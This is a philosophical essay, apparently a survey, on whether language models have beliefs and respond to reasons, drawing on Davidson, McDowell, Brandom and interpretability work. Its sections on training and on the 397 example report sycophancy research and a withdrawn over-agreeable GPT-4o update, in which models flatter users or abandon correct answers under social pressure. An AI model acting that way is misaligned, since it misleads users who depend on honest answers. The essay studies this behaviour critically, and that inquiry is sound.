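The 2020 paper contains a case much like Swampman. On a desert island, sand, sea water and coconuts happen to form an exact duplicate of a person. The duplicate, whom Ludwig calls Robin, appears to build a shelter, look for blackberries and arrange rocks to spell "HELP". Verheggen must say that she has no thoughts. Ludwig then adds Friday, a duplicate of the original person's best friend, who appears on the other side of the island. If Robin's behaviour alone fits two wildly different interpretations, so will Friday's, and when they meet, the two strange interpretations should fit together as well as the two natural ones. So if Robin's behaviour doesn't determine what she thinks, adding Friday won't determine it either.

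Verheggen replies that Ludwig is observing the pair from outside, whereas an interpreter has to talk with people to find out which features of the world they mean. She also says that he assumes what he needs to prove when he describes Robin as producing readily interpretable English. On her reading, Davidson always required that a creature actually be interpreted, not just that someone could interpret it. This would explain why Swampman has no thoughts when it leaves the swamp, but not why it would lack them for long, since it soon starts talking with Davidson's friends.

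Ludwig suggests a compromise on which a thinker must be able to communicate with others but need not have done so. Swampman and Robin would then have thoughts from the start, though not memories. Davidson would have to give up a claim about history, but he could keep the connection between thought and language, and his view would no longer conflict with interpretivism. This seems the better position for an interpretivist.

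### Whether causes can make a belief correct

McDowell raised a different difficulty. A belief is correct or incorrect according to how things are, but on Davidson's account the world only causes beliefs, and causes are neither correct nor incorrect. Triangulation looks like an answer, because a speaker intends her listener to understand her in a certain way, and this intention sets a standard that she fails to meet if he doesn't.

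Lynch (2017), in *Triangular Normativity?*, objects that intending is itself a propositional attitude, so the account assumes what it was supposed to explain. Davidson came to agree, saying in a late essay that the basic triangle is necessary but not sufficient for thought, and that adding language does little to explain thought because anything with language already has thought.

Lynch argues that no further facts about causes would fill the gap. He imagines two creatures that say "That's true" and "That's false" on the same occasions. The first understands truth, while the second says "That's true" whenever it hears something it is disposed to say itself. Nobody could tell them apart by observing how they interact with their surroundings, yet only the first has the idea that a statement can be wrong.

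An interpretivist will deny that such creatures are possible. He will say that if the second one withdraws its mistakes, gives reasons for doing so and checks doubtful claims in all the ways the first does, it understands truth as well as the first. So the example doesn't refute interpretivism, but it does show that a purely causal description of triangulation leaves out what makes a response correct. Davidson could accept this, because he never expected to reduce the mental to the physical. But if triangulation doesn't explain how beliefs can be correct, there is less reason to think beliefs even require it, which is a difficulty for Davidson that Lynch also points out.

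### What an exchange of text leaves out

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer, both hidden from view, and tries to tell which is which. Turing thought a machine's voice, looks and materials shouldn't affect the verdict.

In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson agrees with much of this. He says that if a friend turned out to be made of silicon, he would change his mind about what people can be made of, but not about whether his friend was a person. He simplifies the test by removing the woman and asking only whether the object at the other end is thinking.

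Suppose its answers are in good English and show a wide knowledge of the world. Davidson says the interrogator can conclude that *something* with a knowledge of English is responsible for them. But that might be a programmer who knew what the words stood for and gave the object only rules for connecting words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to take the answers as meaningful, although the object didn't mean anything by them. The interrogator can't rule this out, because he can't see how the object's words are connected with things. Davidson objects that the test hides too much of what happens outside the object, not that it ignores what happens inside.

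Davidson therefore brings the object into the open, where the interrogator can watch how it responds to things they can both perceive. The object's body now matters, since it must be able to respond to many of the same features of the world as the interrogator does. Even this isn't enough for him. If a machine says "That's a dog" when a dog comes into range, its makers may have supplied the sensors and the program that cause it to say so, and it may never have encountered a dog before. Although a brief look at a person tells us a good deal about their past, we may have to watch an artefact until it has acquired a past.

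Davidson leaves open the possibility that computers can think. He treats thought as a matter of degree, as it is in a growing child, and requires that a thinking object be understandable to a human interpreter, resemble a person physically in important ways, and have a suitable history. In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, he says that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must trace back causally to samples of them. He adds that being good at one task, such as chess, isn't enough for thought, because a player needs to understand winning, rules and much else.

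### A text-only model, a model with images and an agent

A language model that handles only text is much like the object behind Turing's screen. Davidson's description of the programmer doesn't quite apply, because nobody wrote rules connecting the model's words. The model also has the broad repertoire that a chess program lacks. But when Ines asks it which petrol station is cheaper, she sees only more words, and the model can't respond to the station, the price board or a passing deer.

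Unlike Swampman, a text-only model has a causal history that connects its words to things. Deer caused people to write about deer, and their writing affected the model's weights. Swampman talks like an English speaker by coincidence, whereas the model does so because it learned from what English speakers wrote. But Swampman will say "deer" when a deer runs in front of it, and the model won't. So Ludwig's compromise, which grants Swampman thoughts despite its lack of history, gives little reason to attribute thoughts to the model. On Davidson's own view, the model is like someone who learned every word the way some people learn "moon", without ever seeing the moon. He thought all such learning must rest on direct contact with things, which the model has never had.

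The model and Ines do share one thing, the text of their conversation. If she says that its third sentence contradicts its first, both of them are responding to the same sentences and to each other. A follower of Davidson could say that the model has the beginnings of thoughts about text, but that wouldn't give it thoughts about deer. Training on people's ratings doesn't obviously complete the triangle either. When a rater who knows about deer marks an answer as wrong, the model changes in response to the rater, but only the rater has responded to any deer.

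A *multimodal* model also takes in images, and sometimes sound. If Ines sends it a photograph of a deer, the deer is a cause of both her remark and its answer. Its training will have included many pictures of deer, so its response also has the kind of causal history that Davidson found lacking in the machine with sensors. The television problem returns, since the nearest common cause is the image file. People who have seen whales only in films can still think about whales, so this doesn't show that the model is responding only to files. But those people have also handled and walked around many other things, and can tell a picture from what it shows. An interpreter would want to know whether the model can make that distinction too, and could ask it, for example, what lies outside the frame or whether the picture shows a toy.

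An agent that acts through tools is the best case for triangulation. Suppose Ines's agent reads the stations' prices online, tells her that the second station is cheaper, and pays for 30 litres there. She arrives to find a higher price on the board and sends a photograph. The agent checks the website again, sees that the page is a day old, and asks the station for a partial refund. Ines and the agent have responded to the same price and to each other's responses, and the price has settled their disagreement. This closely resembles the dispute about the blackberry bush.

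Two doubts remain. First, the agent's body, if it has one, is nothing like a person's, and Davidson said only that it was unclear how much resemblance thought requires. Second, the agent's weights usually stay fixed while it works, so what it learned about the old web page may be lost when the task ends, unless the software keeps a record. That is a reason to credit it with a short history, like that of Mrs T, whose memory was failing, rather than with none. If a thinker needs a history of dealing with things, we can check an agent's records to find out how much of one it has.

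### Borrowing reference from other people's words

Some philosophers think that even a text-only model can refer to things, because its words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training data. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye 2025) retells an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. Lucy, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano. She has therefore referred to him, although she has never met him and believes nothing true about him. She can do this because she picked up his name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen say that a language model does the same, since its training data consists of words with a history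 of meaningful use.

Steffen Koch makes a similar case using Saul Kripke's theory of names, according to which a name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to its bearer. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière instead argue that training on people's preferences can give some of a model's states the function of tracking facts about the world. They argue that this can help solve the *vector grounding problem*, their name for the question of how a model's internal vectors could refer to anything.

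Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that inheritance is enough. Kripke himself said that someone who receives a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. If I hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to my pet aardvark, I don't refer to the emperor when I call the aardvark. A speaker's intentions also settle which meaning an ambiguous word has. Suppose a woman sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would say that she is wrong, even if all her listeners assume that she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model without intentions produces sentences with no meaning.

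Their reasons for denying that models have intentions are weaker than the examples. They point out that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whichever kind of bat is meant. That is true of the initial vector, but a transformer then adjusts it using the surrounding words, so later activations can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. They also argue that because developers train a model to predict tokens, any beliefs it has must be about how tokens go together. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. Mandelkern and Linzen think that if an intention to defer is necessary, it must be very slight, and most speakers couldn't describe it. They admit that they have no clear argument that models have such an intention, but they see no clear argument that models lack it.

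Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a good case that *speakers* need intentions, but a poor one that models can't have them. It is also doubtful that every meaningful sentence needs a speaker. Jumbly Grindrod argues that a model's outputs may be meaningful because they belong to an existing language, even if the model has no mental states that are about anything. An automatic departure board that displays "Lyon 14:05" refers to Lyon, and nobody has to form an intention about that particular train. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could trace the board's meaning to the people who set it up. Each new sentence from a model is harder to trace to anyone in this way, but its words still have their usual meanings for readers.

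Davidson's remark about the programmer implies that an output can be meaningful even if the object that produced it means nothing by it. If Koch or Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that prints "Peano" refers to Peano, but it doesn't follow that the model has any belief about him. (Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald ask whether borrowed meaning can also account for names that a model invents.) Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion isn't evidence that models have no beliefs, because they reach it by assuming that models lack the relevant beliefs and intentions. An interpreter who finds these attitudes in an agent's dealings with prices and petrol stations has a reason to reject that assumption.

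## Second nature and training on human language

Children learn to talk from the people around them, and McDowell thinks this is how they become able to think. If he is right, training a language model on human writing might make it able to think too, or it might only teach the model to sound like someone who thinks.

### How upbringing makes a thinker

In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell tries to explain how an animal could respond to reasons. If natural science can't describe the space of reasons, this ability may seem to come from outside nature. McDowell rejects two answers. *Bald naturalists* say that if the ability is real, science must be able to describe it. *Rampant platonists* say that reasons exist independently of human life, in a realm that minds somehow detect.

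McDowell's own answer extends Aristotle's account of character. Suppose Ines's niece Mia, who is four, gives back a borrowed toy because her father makes her. A few years later she returns things because their owners need them. Her upbringing has given her a *second nature*, capacities that she wasn't born with but that are now as much a part of her as hunger is. McDowell thinks people learn to respond to reasons of every kind in this way, including reasons for belief. He calls the process *Bildung*, a German word for education or formation. Bildung turns humans from mere animals into thinkers, but it isn't supernatural, because human animals normally mature this way.

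Bildung is mainly learning a language. McDowell describes a language as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". When Mia learns the word "promise", she also learns that having promised is a reason to act. McDowell thinks she needn't accept everything she inherits, because each generation can revise the tradition and every thinker has a standing duty to examine it.

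He says little about how upbringing produces this change, because he thinks it is enough to remind philosophers that it happens. That may be enough in the case of children, but it doesn't show which features of upbringing a substitute would need.

The account also has awkward consequences for people who haven't gone through Bildung or have lost what it gave them. Most parents would say that a ten-month-old who pulls a cushion aside to reach a toy thinks the toy is there, though she hasn't yet gone through Bildung. Maura Tumulty's *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons* (2008) raises the problem of people whose rational capacities are severely reduced. McDowell holds that human experience draws on conceptual capacities, which we see most clearly in judgement. That is hard to apply to someone with advanced dementia who makes almost no reasonable judgements. McDowell and Davidson both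 seem forced to say that we are wrong to think such a person has a human mind.

McDowell can say that infants, like animals, are sensitive to their surroundings but don't ask whether a reason is a good one. That doesn't help with an adult who never acquired much language. He could count her as a thinker because members of her species normally become thinkers, but that would rule out a model for a reason unrelated to its training. It seems better to say that initiation comes in degrees, and that a creature can have some beliefs without responding fully to reasons.

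### Following a norm and conforming to a regularity

Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who learns to count in twos. He writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, and then continues 1004, 1008, 1012. He has made a mistake if the rule was "add 2". But everything he wrote up to 1000 also fits the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that", so his past behaviour alone doesn't show which rule he was following.

The American philosopher Robert Brandom calls the view that following a rule is just behaving in a regular way *regularism*. Regularists can't explain the pupil's mistake, because whatever he writes will fit some regularity. The opposite view, *regulism*, is that he must consult a stated rule at each step. But he would then need a second rule for applying the first, and so on without end. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues instead that people follow norms by taking part in a practice of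 treating one another's performances as correct or incorrect.

Brandom's *inferentialism* is the view that a sentence gets its meaning from its role in inference: what supports it, what follows from it and what it rules out. Someone who asserts a sentence undertakes a *commitment*, and may or may not have an *entitlement* to it. Brandom calls keeping track of commitments and entitlements *scorekeeping*.

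Mia says that whales are fish. This commits her to the claim that they have gills, and rules out the claim that they are mammals. She points out that they have fins and live in the sea, which gives her some entitlement to what she said. Ines replies that whales come up for air and feed their young on milk. Mia now has to defend her claim or withdraw it, and if she withdraws it she should stop saying that whales have gills.

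Brandom contrasts a parrot trained to squawk "red" at red things with a person who reports that they are red. The parrot may sort objects just as well, but it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or ruling out "green". A text-only language model can't see anything red, but it handles these inferences easily. The claim that it merely conforms to inferential norms therefore needs a different argument.

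### Mia's correction and a model's training

Pretraining penalises a model more heavily the less probability it gave to the next token in the text. The usual penalty is −ln P(token). If the text reads "Whales are mammals", the penalty for "mammals" is about 0.5 if the model gave it a probability of 0.6, and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. But where an old book contains the sentence "Whales are fish", the same formula penalises the model for giving "fish" a low probability. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, describes this as optimising for likelihood instead of evidential warrant.

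Children also learn much of their language without being corrected. In 1970 Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon found that parents' approval depended mainly on whether what a child said was true, and hardly at all on whether it was grammatical. So Mia, like a model, takes in many sentences without correction, but adults also correct her when she says something false. A model in pretraining reads about many such corrections but receives none, although McDowell's store of wisdom about reasons is spread throughout the text it reads.

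Learning from preferences looks more like correction. People compare two answers, and developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score r so that

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

They then adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. A person has judged the answers, but the language model receives only a number, not the judge's reason. The judge may also have preferred an answer because it was flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. It said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited this tendency.

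Some developers do give reasons. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles, which they also used to generate feedback. Sarma replies that the principles still end up as part of a single score.

Flattery gives a model no advantage in training when a program checks its answers and rewards only correct ones. If the task is to factorise a number, the program multiplies the factors and rewards the model only if their product is that number. But a program that checks only the answer also rewards a correct answer reached by bad reasoning. By contrast, if Mia said that whales aren't fish because they are covered in fur, Ines would agree that they aren't fish but tell her that whales have no fur.

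In one short conversation, Mia gets a verdict that depends on the truth, a reason for it, and the chance to argue. Training supplies parts of this at different stages, and it changes the model's weights without the model having to accept anything. A conversation in which a user challenges the finished model may therefore be the better comparison with Mia's.

### Those who deny that models have been initiated

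In *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, Sambrotta (2026) defends the original article's conclusion that language models stand outside the space of reasons.

1. To understand a claim, a speaker must respond to inferential norms as norms, and undertake commitments.
2. Training teaches a model only which words tend to occur with which others.
3. No statistical regularity, however complicated, amounts to following a norm.
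4. So a model only simulates understanding.

Sambrotta says that when adults correct a child, they classify what she said as wrong, but they also treat her as having committed herself and expect her to answer for it. He thinks such practices help constitute the norms of language.

The second step repeats the redescription fallacy, since the training objective doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. The third step is right about regularism, but the same point applies to Mia, because a complete list of the regularities in her speech would also leave out whether she had made a mistake. So the difference between her and the model must lie in her position among people who hold her to account.

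Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, treats this position as the only test. In a conversation between a person and a model, he says, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people bear responsibility, and the model's output has no standing until someone takes it up. He requires a participant in the practice of giving reasons to be open to challenge and sanction, and to suffer the consequences of losing entitlements. Fenoglio accepts that some models can report on their internal states to a limited extent, but no behaviour could satisfy his criterion, because it concerns a participant's position in the practice. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

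This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for a model's errors, but it is less convincing as an account of belief. Mia can believe there is a spider under her bed without telling anyone, so nobody has had a chance to hold her to it. Fenoglio could say that she can do this only because others have held her to similar claims, but then he needs to explain what those earlier exchanges gave her. If they gave her a capacity, we can ask whether a model has acquired it in another way.

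Sambrotta also considers a middle position, that models make *proto-assertions* like those of young children learning to speak. He rejects it because he thinks models follow a different kind of norm, a statistical one, rather than partly grasping inferential norms. He calls their outputs "degenerate speech acts", which look like assertions although nobody has undertaken the commitments that assertions carry. On his account, users treat these outputs as assertions in a kind of make-believe. That may be how some people use chatbots, but it fits poorly when a user asks a model for a reason, finds the reason bad and explains to the model why.

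### Those who allow some form of participation

Brandom distinguishes *sapience*, the ability to understand and use concepts, from *sentience*, the kind of awareness animals have. Most of his followers think sapience requires sentience. Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) argues that sapience is possible without sentience, and applies this view to language models.

His earlier work shows how an inferentialist could reach that conclusion. *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (Simonelli 2023) distinguishes two versions of the theory. *Strong inferentialists* include rules that connect sentences with perceptions and actions, such as the rule for saying "That's red" when looking at a tomato. *Hyper-inferentialists* explain meaning only by rules that connect sentences with other sentences. Most philosophers take Brandom to be a strong inferentialist. On that version, a text-only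 model is missing part of what gives "red" its meaning, but on the hyper-inferentialist version its inability to see doesn't matter.

This removes one obstacle, but hyper-inferentialists still say that the rules connect sentences *normatively*. A defender of models has to show that the models are subject to those rules and don't just produce sentences that conform to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the whole approach because they think outputs have no meaning without the right intentions, however concepts are related.

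Reto Gubelmann argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) that words get their meaning from norms for their use in a community. A model therefore doesn't have to solve the grounding problem as philosophers usually state it, by first attaching its symbols to things. But in another 2024 paper he argued that current models don't perform speech acts, because using language is a way of acting and only autonomous organisms have the intentions that action requires. His view therefore allows a model's words to have meaning even though the model isn't yet a speaker. He added that transformers have taken a first step away from being mere mechanisms.

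Arai and Tsugawa (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* that inferentialism suits language models better than theories on which words represent the world. They think truth and meaning arise only in the exchange between a model and whoever it is talking to, including another model. They admit that this fits awkwardly with Brandom's emphasis on assertion and on rational, sapient speakers. Their view makes it easier to say that a conversation contains reasons than that the model has any. McDowell would also deny that truth arises only in conversation, because whales are mammals whatever Mia and Ines say to each other.

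### Whether optimisation rules out responding to reasons

Sarma offers an argument that would settle the matter without looking at any model's behaviour.

1. A system governed by norms must treat some limits as absolute, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one.
2. Training on human preferences puts all values on a single scale, and the resulting system always pursues the highest score.
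3. On a single scale, any value can give way to enough of another.
4. So no such system can be governed by norms.

If accuracy adds 100 points to a score, for example, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. In Sarma's view, teaching a model to refuse certain requests doesn't help, because refusal is only another option with a high score. An outside filter doesn't help either, since it shows that the model itself lacks the limit.

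If a history of optimisation excludes responsiveness to reasons, then people aren't responsive to reasons either, because they also learn from reward. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets. The same difference drives learning in a standard class of algorithms. Mia's father praises her for returning the toy, and natural selection shaped the brain that learns from his praise.

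Sarma replies that optimisation doesn't determine everything a human does. Evolution produced creatures that carry out adaptations without calculating their effect on fitness, and the prefrontal cortex can override the pull of reward. Someone trying to maximise profits could still refrain from fraud, even if he ends up committing it.

But a language model's training relates to its later behaviour in much the same way. The training procedure maximises a score. When Ines asks the finished model a question, it computes probabilities for the next token from fixed weights, and nothing calculates a reward. Even software that always picks the most probable token isn't choosing by reward. The model, too, acts on what earlier optimisation left in it. It may still trade accuracy for approval, but researchers have to study the model to find out, as they would a person. So the second step fails for ordinary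 deployed models.

The first step is also doubtful as a condition for belief. Sarma argues that a faulty system can't reliably reason its way to the conclusion that it is faulty, so the signal to stop must bypass reasoning, as pain does when someone touches a hot stove. But pulling a hand away isn't responding to a reason in McDowell's sense, since the person doesn't ask whether the pain is a good reason. Much good reasoning also involves weighing one consideration against another. A doctor who weighs a blood test against a patient's symptoms is responding to reasons, even though she treats neither as absolute.

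We can't tell which capacity a model has just from the fact that optimisation produced it, but this doesn't show that models respond to reasons.

### A withdrawn claim about 397

Suppose a model tells Ines that 397 isn't prime, because 17 × 23 = 397. She answers that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 3 is 51, which makes 391. The model apologises and says that 397 is prime. That answer is correct and Ines's objection was sound, but the model may have changed its answer only because she objected.

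In Brandom's terms, Ines has removed the model's entitlement to say that 397 isn't prime, but she hasn't entitled it to say that 397 is prime, since the number might have other factors. Someone who followed her reason would try the primes up to 19, which is far enough for any number below 400. None of them divides 397, so that person could then say it is prime. The model that only agrees with its user would say so without checking.

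A model might still print the right steps out of habit, so Ines should vary the reasons she gives separately from the pressure she applies. She could say only that she doesn't think the answer is right, which is a reason to check the answer but not to reverse it. In another conversation, she could make no objection and ask what 23 tickets cost at 17 euros each. A model that responded to reasons might notice, on reaching 391, that its earlier claim was unsupported. She could also insist that 397 must be prime because it ends in 7. Her conclusion is true, but the model should reject her reason, since 27 also ends in 7 and isn't prime. If, across many such cases, the model's answers depend on how good her reasons are and hardly at all on how much she insists, it responds to reasons in the interpretivist's sense. Fenoglio would say it still lacks the position of a participant.

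Researchers have mostly studied the first kind of variation. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues told models that they didn't think an answer was right and asked whether the model was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions. They also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one, which suggests that preference training is one cause.

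*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) also varied the kind of challenge, testing versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medical questions. The models changed their answers to fit the challenge in about 58% of cases. In about 44% of all cases the change was from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15% it was from right to wrong. These shares don't by themselves show sensitivity to reasons, because they depend on how often the models began with a right answer. Challenges that included citations caused the most changes from right to wrong. This is more a problem for users than evidence that the models are irrational, since a citation normally supports a claim and a person might also have given way to one.

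Models can also revise their answers too rarely. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them advice from another model, and let them answer again. The models changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer than when it was hidden, although the evidence was the same. They also gave too much weight to opposing advice compared with supporting advice. We would expect neither effect from a thinker who follows only the evidence. All these experiments used models that have since been replaced, so the rates may be quite different today, but they show how a model can fail the test.

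People fail it too. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given an obviously wrong answer aloud. The participants agreed with the actors on about a third of these trials. They agreed much less often when they could write their answers privately, which suggests that most of them had gone along without being convinced.

Better evidence that a model has been persuaded is what else it revises before the conversation ends, for example whether it also withdraws a claim that 794 has 17 as a factor because 794 is twice 397. Asking it again in a fresh conversation is a less reliable check. A person who returned to their first answer would seem not to have been persuaded, but a model is likely to do so even if Ines gave it an excellent reason, because its weights haven't changed.

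## What findings about a system's architecture can show

Ines doesn't need to know anything about a model's weights to test whether it responds to her reasons. A follower of Davidson might also make the *immunity claim*, which is that nothing researchers later find in the weights could overturn her result.

1. A system has beliefs if and only if what it does, and what it would do in other circumstances, makes sense as the conduct of a largely rational believer.
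2. A finding about how a system works inside doesn't change what it does or would do.
3. So no such finding can count against its having beliefs.

The conclusion doesn't follow. An X-ray doesn't change whether a bone is broken, but it can be strong evidence that it isn't. An architectural finding could likewise be evidence about whether a model has beliefs, because it might show what the model would do in a situation nobody has tried. The premises support only the weaker claim that if two systems would behave alike in every circumstance, either both have beliefs or neither does. Even this depends on the first premise, which some philosophers reject because a machine could produce the right behaviour in the wrong way.

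### Davidson's artificial man

In *The Material Mind* (1973), Davidson imagines that scientists have built a man out of water and other cheap materials. They based the design of this man, whom he calls Art, on everything they know about human brains and bodies. Art behaves like anyone else, and his makers can explain each of his movements in physical terms. Davidson asks how much psychology they would know as a result.

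Davidson thinks they would still have to interpret Art as charitably as they interpret other people. Their knowledge of physics would give them only one shortcut, which Davidson considers unimportant. Instead of arranging experiments, they could take Art apart and work out what he would do in fully specified circumstances. They would then have to interpret the predicted behaviour.

Davidson took up the same question about computers in *Representation and Interpretation* (1990). A program, described formally, specifies how a machine passes from some symbols and internal states to others. It doesn't refer to anything outside the machine, and Davidson held that what a thought is about depends partly on things outside the thinker. So engineers who knew every line of a program couldn't tell from the program alone what the machine was thinking, or whether it was thinking at all.

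So we can't conclude from a description of a network that it has beliefs or that it lacks them. But the shortcut Davidson dismissed is more useful for language models than it was for Art, because people want to know how a model will behave before they rely on it.

### Machines that look up their answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that seems to refute the first premise. Its programmers list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. When a judge types a message, the machine finds the conversations that begin with that message, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three messages, and so on. The judge can't tell the machine from a person. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that its answers showed only the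 intelligence of its programmers.

Nobody could build this machine, because there are too many possible conversations to list. With just 100 sensible choices for each message, there would be 100⁴⁰, or 10⁸⁰, conversations of 40 messages, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. But interpretivists aim to explain what belief is, so even a machine that nobody could build can be a counterexample. Peacocke's example of a brainless body, controlled by a computer on Mars with a similar list, extends the problem from typing to everything a person does.

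Peacocke's example needs only the computer and its list, not the Martians. Byrne points out that it would be worse for interpretivists if it did need Martians with evil intentions, because an interpreter would then have to know whether the Martians had thoughts before she could interpret the body. The Martians might turn out to be puppets of the Venusians, who might be puppets of someone else, and she could never finish.

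An interpretivist could accept that these machines have beliefs, which is consistent but will convince few people. Davidson could instead deny that Block's machine has beliefs because of its history, since the programmers chose every line in advance and the words are really theirs. But this argument wouldn't exclude a machine whose list came about by chance, and an interpretivist who accepts Ludwig's compromise and requires no history can't use it.

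A better reply uses Davidson's claim that reasons are causes. Suppose the machine accuses the butler of lying and, when the judge asks why, prints that the hotel was closed. The accusation and the reason are two lines of one stored conversation. Nothing the machine stores about the hotel affects what it prints about the butler, and an engineer could change one line without affecting the others. So the machine doesn't seem to make the accusation for that reason, or for any other. It would still pass the behavioural test Davidson could use for Inspector Clouseau, because its list of stored conversations also includes some in which the accuser learns that the hotel was open and withdraws the accusation.

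This reply relies on a fact about how the machine works inside, so Davidson can't combine it with the immunity claim. He has to admit that people would have no beliefs if their brains worked by looking up answers in a list. That concession helps Churchland very little, because a human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses, far too few to store 10⁸⁰ conversations. A language model with 70 billion weights can't be a complete list either, though it may have memorised many common exchanges.

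### Attributing beliefs from behaviour alone

Some philosophers nevertheless argue from a model's behaviour without examining its internals. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and give true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died on the scaffold during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but nobody had called him that before, so the model can't have borrowed the reference from its training data. The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name for Robespierre.

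They also describe a harder task, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, names its parts, and uses those names to describe the picture. They expect models to succeed but leave it to others to establish how reliably.

Lederman and Mahowald attribute attitudes to something only if explaining what it does by beliefs and desires is simpler than the rival explanations, or predicts more accurately in a wide range of circumstances. Gravity explains an apple's fall as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and predicts more. But it is much easier to explain why someone buys a coffee by their desire for one than by the biology of their cells. Without claiming that interpretivism is true, Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks it might be should become more confident that models have beliefs, desires and intentions. That is reasonable, but one invented name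 is weak evidence for the large, coherent set of attitudes that Davidson requires.

In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita objects that interpretivists attribute mental states too freely. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but he thinks this doesn't correspond to reality. In his view, most philosophers and cognitive scientists use words such as "believe" for states of living minds and brains, so applying them to computers risks confusion.

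Lederman and Mahowald's criterion rules out attributing wants to the vacuum cleaner, since a map of the flat and a few rules predict its path at least as well. DeVita's point about "believe" is harder to assess. He acknowledges that philosophers disagree about what belief is, and interpretivists are among those who deny that it must be a state of a brain. He is right that readers may assume a model with "beliefs" also has feelings, but writers can correct that assumption and still use the word.

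DeVita suggests describing models with "cognitive graphs". A system is in a *K-state*, the counterpart of knowledge, if it takes a question, consults its stored information and returns a single true answer. In a *B-state* it attaches a certainty between 0 and 1 to its answer, and in a *D-state* it ranks the possible answers by some goal. These terms are neutral, but a library catalogue could also be in a K-state, so the terms don't distinguish it from a model that changes its answer when someone gives it a good reason. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to find out whether models contain anything like these states.

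### Starting from the physical facts

In 1974, David Lewis imagined a man called Karl and stated the problem of radical interpretation as "Given P, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest", meaning his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with Davidson's version, in which the interpreter has only facts about behaviour, and prefers Lewis's because it lets internal mechanisms play a part.

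The contrast is less sharp than it looks. As Byrne notes, Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out. A follower of Davidson could accept all of Lewis's facts and reply that they matter only because they determine what Karl would do.

Chalmers adapts the problem to machines. *Propositional interpretability* is his term for explaining an AI system by its attitudes to propositions. The interpreter starts from the system's weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and from relevant facts about its surroundings. The long-term aim is a *thought log* of these attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows "generalized" attitudes that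 even a thermostat could have. A log of these might be very useful for predicting what a system will do, but it would not show whether the system believes anything in the ordinary sense.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), also think internal evidence may settle more than behaviour can. They note that we have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but "perfect internal access". Such access helps a *representationalist*, who takes a belief to be an internal representation with the right causal role. But even though researchers can read every number in a network, they still have to work out what the numbers represent and whether the representations guide behaviour in a stable way.

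Friedman and Duede want researchers to start with behaviour instead. They borrow an example from a 2017 paper by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues. Certain fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field they produce. Researchers had studied the fish's nervous system by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that whole-body signals come mainly from other fish, while prey affect only a small area of the body. They then applied signals to small areas and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

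Friedman and Duede conclude that we should observe models in many kinds of conversation, varying their instructions, the prompts, the tools they can use and how much of the earlier conversation they can see. This is good advice, since an experimenter who doesn't know what a model does can't know what to look for inside it. But the fish researchers did eventually look inside, and what they found explained the behavior they had observed. Friedman and Duede accept this, so their disagreement with Goldstein and Levinstein is mostly about which evidence should come first.

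### Predicting answers that nobody has asked for

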